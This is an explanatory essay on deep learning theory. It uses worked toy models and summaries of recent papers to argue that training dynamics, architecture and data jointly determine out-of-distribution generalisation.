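But in most networks K changes during training, and the formula requires its value at every step. Researchers can therefore calculate the prediction exactly only after training the network, when they could test it directly. Predicting K in advance, at least approximately, is a task for theories of training dynamics, such as the research programme called learning mechanics.

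## The case for studying training dynamics and architecture together

Training dynamics are the step-by-step changes in a network's weights and in the function they compute. The architecture determines which functions the network can compute and how a gradient step changes the function it currently computes. The dynamics determine which of those functions the network reaches from its starting weights.

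Neither architecture nor training dynamics alone is enough to predict what a network will do out of distribution. A transformer can store a fact in both directions, so its architecture alone does not predict the reversal curse. The update rule alone does not predict feature contamination, because gradient descent on the same data makes a ReLU network learn the background while a linear network learns almost none of it.

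### Two features and two architectures

To see how training dynamics and architecture interact, suppose a model has to predict y = 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. Let a feature's strength s be the average product of the feature and the answer, which is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Saxe's lecture slides, *Models of representation learning dynamics*, give equations that cover this case when the model is trained on the squared error by gradient descent with very small steps.

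A one-layer linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and each weight follows

τ dw/dt = s − w,

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Starting from zero, the weight at time t is s · (1 − e^(−t/τ)). The share of its final value that it has reached does not depend on s, so the model learns both features equally fast.

Now let each feature pass through two weights in a row, u and v, so that its total weight is a = uv. This model can compute exactly the same functions as the first. But the gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u, so both weights change slowly while they are small. If u and v start out equal, their product follows

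τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Early in training, a grows like e^(2st/τ), so the strong feature grows like e^(4t/τ) and the weak one like e^(2t/τ). The gap between them widens until the strong feature is almost fully learned.

Suppose an example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the right answer is 5. The OOD test reverses the sign of the strong feature, so x₁ = −1, but the right answer is still positive. The next table shows how much of each feature the models have learned when a starts at 0.001, and what they output on the reversed example.

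| Time | One layer: both features | Two layers: strong feature | Two layers: weak feature | One layer: output | Two layers: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 63% | 3% | 1% | 0.63 | −0.03 |
| 2.5τ | 92% | 92% | 13% | 0.92 | −1.45 |
| 4τ | 98% | 100% | 75% | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 5τ | 99% | 100% | 96% | 0.99 | 0.87 |

At 2.5τ, both models have learned 92% of the strong feature, and both give a positive output on the original example. On the reversed example, the one-layer model's output is still positive, but the two-layer model's is negative because it has learned only 13% of the weak feature. If training continues, the two-layer model's output becomes positive at about 3.8τ, and both models' outputs approach 1.

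Even then, neither model is robust. With x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, both eventually output −1, because the training data give the strong feature twice the weight. Longer training removes only the part of the failure caused by learning the features at different speeds.

How the neurons are connected matters as well as the number of layers. In the two-layer model above, each feature has its own path. If every hidden neuron instead receives both features and feeds a single output, the two features grow together from small starting weights in a ratio of about 2 to 1. The model then learns the same share of each, as the one-layer model does.

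### When the gap persists

The gap remains if training stops too early, and how early that is depends on the starting weights. A feature is half learned at time

t = τ · ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s),

where a₀ is the starting value of a. For a₀ = 0.001, this is 1.9τ for the strong feature and 3.5τ for the weak one. For a₀ = 0.000001, it is 3.6τ and 6.9τ, so the period in which the model relies almost entirely on the strong feature is about twice as long. A feature that starts at exactly zero never grows.

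The gap can also be permanent. In the example, the model could not predict y exactly without the weak feature, so some error remained until it had learned that feature. Suppose instead that y is +1 or −1, and that x₁ = 2y and x₂ = y. The strengths are still 2 and 1, but either feature alone is enough to predict y exactly. Training stops changing the weights once the prediction equals y.

A one-layer model that starts from zero ends with weights of 0.4 on the strong feature and 0.2 on the weak one, so the weak feature contributes 20% of the output. In the two-layer model, each weight grows at a percentage rate proportional to its feature's strength and to the error, which is the same for both features. The weak feature is half as strong, so the logarithm of its weight rises half as much. When the error reaches zero, the strong feature's weight has grown 489-fold, from 0.001 to 0.489, and the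 weak one's only √489 ≈ 22-fold, to 0.022. The weak feature contributes just 2% of the output, and further training will not change this because no error remains. If the strong feature is missing in testing, the one-layer model's output falls from 1 to 0.2 and the two-layer model's falls to 0.02, which is so small that a little noise could easily reverse its sign.

This is a simple case of gradient starvation, made much worse by the second layer. It also illustrates the idea behind the neural race reduction, which Saxe uses to extend the analysis to non-linear networks. A network contains many pathways from input to output, and they race to reduce the same error. The fastest pathways leave little error for the others to learn from. A pathway that serves many kinds of input has an advantage because it gets more training than one that serves only a few.

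### Learning in stages

In the two-layer example, the loss falls quickly as the model learns the strong feature, then levels off, then falls again as the model learns the weak one. Many larger networks also learn in stages. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proposes a shared reason for these stages.

A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that if training cannot improve a narrow network any further, a wider network has weights that compute the same function and also give a gradient of zero. These weights are typically a saddle, because the wider network could use its extra units to do better. Training slows near the saddle, and the loss levels off.

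A wide network can behave like a narrow one for part of training. Two hidden neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron. When training passes close to such a state, a network with many neurons acts as if it had only a few. At each stage of training, it starts using one or a few more.

On this account, a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units. What that means depends on the architecture.

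| Architecture | What increases from stage to stage |
|---|---|
| Linear network | The rank of the map, which is the number of independent directions it uses |
| ReLU network | The number of kinks in the function |
| Convolutional network | The number of kernels, the small filters that it slides over an image |
| Self-attention | The number of attention heads |

This measure is useful because researchers can define it without looking at a failure. It also defines simplicity the same way for several architectures, which the other measures have not done.

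The stages can arise in two ways. In linear networks they come from the data, because the network learns stronger patterns faster, as in the example with two features. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, they come from differences between the starting weights. The simplest equation with this behaviour is dv/dt = v², where a larger weight grows at a faster relative rate. If one weight starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0008, the first reaches 1 at t = 999, when the second is still at about 0.004.

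The theory predicts different behaviour for linear networks and linear self-attention, and simulations confirm this. Adding units hardly affects a linear network, but it shortens the plateaus in linear self-attention because the largest starting weights are then closer together. Making all the patterns in the data equally strong removes the later plateaus in the linear network but only shortens those in self-attention. Predicting these differences requires knowing both the data and the architecture.

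The theory analyses the dynamics of only two-layer networks, although simulations of some deeper ones show similar stages. Large random starting weights generally prevent the stages, and networks with the tanh activation function probably do not follow this pattern in general. Zhang and colleagues did not test their networks out of distribution. The number of units describes how complex the network's function is, but does not determine which of several equally complex functions the network has reached. For a target such as x², a ReLU network that gains more kinks fits the training range better but still continues in a straight line outside it.

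### A detour on the way to generalising

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, studied training dynamics with a direct OOD test. They trained models to reproduce their input exactly. In the simplest version, the input is a pair of numbers that stand for two concepts, such as size and colour. The training examples lie in two clusters, one around (μ₁, 0) and the other around (0, μ₂), so each example contains only one concept. The test input is the combination (μ₁, μ₂).

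A one-layer linear model learns each concept independently. Its output for a concept approaches the right value at the rate

σ² + μ²/2,

where μ is the strength of the concept and σ measures how much the examples vary in that direction. With strengths of 2 and 1 and σ = 0.05, the rates are about 2.0 and 0.5, so the model learns the strong concept four times as fast. At the test point, its output moves steadily towards the right answer.

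A two-layer linear model can take a detour. Let w₁₁ and w₂₂ be the total weights from each input to its own output, which should both end at 1, and let w₂₁ be the weight from the strong first concept to the second output, which should end at 0. At the test point, the second output is

w₂₁ · μ₁ + w₂₂ · μ₂.

While all the weights are small, each grows exponentially, in this example at rates of about 4.0 for w₁₁, 2.5 for w₂₁ and 1.0 for w₂₂. If w₂₁ starts positive, it soon makes the second output larger. This helps at the test point, where both concepts are present, but it is an error on training examples that contain only the first concept. Once w₁₁ is large, training pushes w₂₁ back towards zero. The second output then falls and the test loss rises, until w₂₂ grows enough to produce the correct second output from the second concept.

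The OOD loss can therefore fall, rise and fall again while the training loss only falls. A researcher who measured OOD performance once, early in training, might conclude that the model had already learned to combine the concepts. The effect was strongest in low dimensions. With 64 dimensions, the OOD loss fell more slowly for a while but did not rise.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in image-generating diffusion models. They trained the models on big red, big blue and small red circles and tested them on small blue ones. The models again learned the concept with the stronger signal first, and the researchers could reverse the order by changing the contrast between the colours. The models' output moved towards the stronger concept, and the test loss then rose, before they learned to draw small blue circles. This is good evidence for the theory, because the researchers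 predicted the detour from a linear model and found it in a much more complex one. However, the task was very simple, with only two concepts.

The theory also includes a case where the model never generalises. If one of the wrong weights suppresses w₂₂ before w₂₂ has begun to grow, the output for that concept goes to zero and stays there. As with the redundant features, more of the same training would not help.

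### The same training rule in different networks

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) tested whether stochastic gradient descent alone explains why large networks generalise. They generated noisy training data with a small "teacher" network and trained larger "student" networks on it, using fresh examples at every step.

When they trained only the first layer, larger students did worse. For networks with a sigmoidal activation function (an S-shaped curve), a low learning rate and little noise, the final error is proportional to

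L + M/√3,

where M is the number of hidden units in the teacher and L is the number of extra units in the student. With four units in the teacher, a student with eight units has about 2.7 times the error of a student with four. The extra units have nothing to learn from the teacher, so they fit the noise.

When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers, larger sigmoidal students generalised better instead. The hidden units seemed to share the work, so their errors partly averaged out. Since the training rule was the same in both cases, it cannot by itself explain how well a network generalises. Goldt and colleagues conclude that an explanation must include at least the algorithm, the architecture and the data. Their tests were in-distribution, so they support this conclusion for OOD data only indirectly.

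### Deep layers and the tunnel effect

The tunnel effect is a proposed explanation of how depth could harm OOD performance. According to the original hypothesis, the early layers of an oversized network extract useful features. The later layers, called the tunnel, compress these features and discard information that a new task might need.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested this on 64 image networks. They trained linear classifiers on each layer's features, using other image datasets as the OOD test. This measures how well features transfer to new classes, not how well a finished classifier recognises familiar objects in new surroundings. They compared the accuracy from the last layer of features with the accuracy from the best layer, and in a network without a tunnel the last layer retains 100% of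 the best layer's accuracy.

The effect was strong in 39 of the networks, medium in 13, weak in 8 and negligible in 4. In one comparison, the same architecture had a tunnel from layer 9 to layer 16 when the training images were 32 pixels wide, but only from layer 13 to layer 16 when they were 224 pixels wide. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share of accuracy retained from 64% to 78%.

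Harun and colleagues also ranked the variables by influence. More training classes, higher resolution, and cropping and flipping the images helped most. Great depth and a large first filter or patch size did some harm. Whether the network was convolutional or a vision transformer mattered least. The ranking is uncertain, because the statistical models behind it explained only 44% to 73% of the variation. But it suggests that the training images determine much of what the deep layers do, and that some apparent differences between architectures may come from the data people usually train them on.

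The study also gives a reason to distrust small experiments. Researchers had found the tunnel effect in networks trained on small images with few classes. Most of the widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes did not have it, although ResNet-50 did.

### Building in the right bias

If architecture and dynamics together determine what a network learns, a designer could try to build in a bias that leads to the right function. *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) tries this on puzzles modelled on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Each input is an image of a coloured object and an instruction to move it in one of two directions. With two shapes and two colours, this gives eight combinations, and the networks trained on four. The hardest test used the one combination that differs from every training combination in at least two respects.

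A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer all learned the training combinations, but none got a single image right in the hardest test. A network designed for the task got every image right. It copies pixels from the input to produce its output, choosing a column first and then a row, which makes it easy to move whole rows and columns together.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis then looked at which pixels the network copied and where it put them. The network moved rows and columns and had not learned to treat the object as a unit. When they trained the same architecture to rotate objects instead, it failed on the hardest test, as did all the other architectures. They conclude that a high out-of-distribution score does not show that a network has learned features it can recombine.

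The result shows that success on one kind of shift is weak evidence about another, even when the score is 100%. That score may still be all that matters to someone who only needs to move objects. The experiment is small, and the researchers did little to tune the standard networks, so a better-tuned transformer might have done better.

### Two research programmes

The UK AISI agenda lists training dynamics and inductive bias among its proposed research problems. It calls for the simplest settings in which an OOD failure is the most probable outcome of training, to replace after-the-fact stories such as "the model latched onto a brittle shortcut". Levine's open problem about the coin is one attempt to state such a setting precisely.

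The agenda also includes mapping the different kinds of solution that training can reach. Researchers would find a few quantities that distinguish these solutions, work out which training conditions lead to each solution, and monitor the quantities during training to intervene early. A related question is whether networks have critical periods, in which early training creates a bias that later training cannot undo. The model in the redundant-features example behaves this way, since it permanently stops learning the weak feature once the strong one has removed the error.

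In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe a broader programme called learning mechanics. They argue that parts of a theory of deep learning are starting to emerge, though they call current understanding primitive and expect the rest to take sustained effort. They are optimistic partly because anyone who trains a network can record every weight and gradient. Developing the theory is difficult because architecture, data, task and learning rule interact in complicated ways.

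Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from the basic equations of training and makes numerical predictions that experiments can refute. Their evidence that such a theory is possible includes cases that researchers can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks, and simplifications that appear when networks become infinitely wide. It also includes simple empirical laws, such as the steady fall of the loss as models and datasets grow.

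One criticism of learning mechanics is that it has mostly explained known facts. Its best-known practical success is a set of rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as a network gets wider, but engineers can also find such rules by experiment or from very simple models. Another criticism is that the programme is narrower than its name suggests, because it does not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned.

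This second criticism is especially relevant to OOD failure. Learning mechanics mainly concerns averages over many weights and inputs, whereas an OOD failure may depend on how one network treats one unusual kind of input. Simon and colleagues also expect the theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and many of the clearest examples of OOD failure, including the red pixel and the brackets, are small or handcrafted. Learning mechanics could therefore achieve its aims and still not explain these failures, which would need other theories.

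### Data as a third factor

The most direct objection to studying training dynamics and architecture together is that this leaves out the data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside a network, and that these structures determine how it generalises. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, as the studies of random seeds show. Developers mostly try to control a model's behaviour by choosing its training data, so they need to know which data lead to which structures.

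They also use singular learning theory to argue that even a perfect description of the goal may not be enough. With too few examples, a simple solution with a slightly higher loss can be more probable than a complex one that does what the designers want.

The objection is right that a theory of dynamics and architecture must also account for the data. In the two-feature example, the strengths of 2 and 1 come from the data. If both were 1, the two-layer model would learn the features together and there would be no gap. The tunnel effect suggests that, in image networks, the data can matter more than the choice of architecture.

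Architecture and training dynamics still matter when the data are fixed. On the same data, the one-layer and two-layer models learn the weak feature at very different speeds, and when features are redundant they end up with different functions. In the equations, the properties of the data that matter are how strongly each feature correlates with the answer and whether the features are redundant. Nobody has a comparable description for natural images and text. For example, there is no accepted way to calculate from the data, before training a model, that two programming languages have more in common with each other than with the design of a jet engine, even though this is obvious to people. A theory of data may therefore be the hardest part of the programme.

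### Whether the theories reach large models

Another objection is that networks with two layers and tiny starting weights have little to do with current language models. The exact solutions for two-layer linear networks assume nearly uncorrelated inputs, but words and pixels are correlated. Several of the effects also weaken under more realistic conditions. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus, more dimensions weaken the detour, and more varied images reduce the tunnel.

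Some results from simple models do carry over to more realistic ones. The detour appeared in diffusion models, and experiments on a 24-layer transformer agreed with the derivation of the reversal curse from a simple model. But these models were all far smaller than the leading ones. Sophisticated theories of learning may also have explained so little about the leading models because the important complexity is in the data. That would be a reason to study data more, but the learner's bias would still matter, since no learner can generalise without one.

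For now, simple theories are most useful for suggesting what to measure. They predict that OOD performance can get worse for a while during training, that smaller starting weights can make a network rely more on strong features, and that redundant features are the ones a network is likely to neglect permanently. Researchers can test these predictions in a larger model without a complete theory of it. But if runs with different seeds learn different rules, a theory may only be able to give the probability of each rule.

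### Fixing failures without a theory

Engineers can often fix a failure without knowing how training produced it. Retraining the last layer repairs most of the Waterbirds failure, adding a few long examples to the training data helps with multiplication, and training on reversed text helps with the reversal curse. Simon and colleagues themselves point out that people built steam engines before they had a theory of thermodynamics.

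However, someone has to notice a failure before fixing it, and usually also has to know what the new data will look like. Balancing the groups in Waterbirds required knowing that the background was the problem. A developer who does not know which features will change will find it harder to decide what to balance or add. A theory could help most here, by identifying in advance the features that a network is likely to neglect.

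Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that a shallow, purely empirical understanding of a powerful and dangerous technology is unlikely to be safe enough. This is a reason to want a theory, but not evidence that one is achievable. Most of the successful predictions so far came from studying what an architecture can express or where a network stores its facts. Theories of training dynamics have predicted fewer new OOD effects, and the detour in diffusion models disappears with further training, so nobody needed to fix it.
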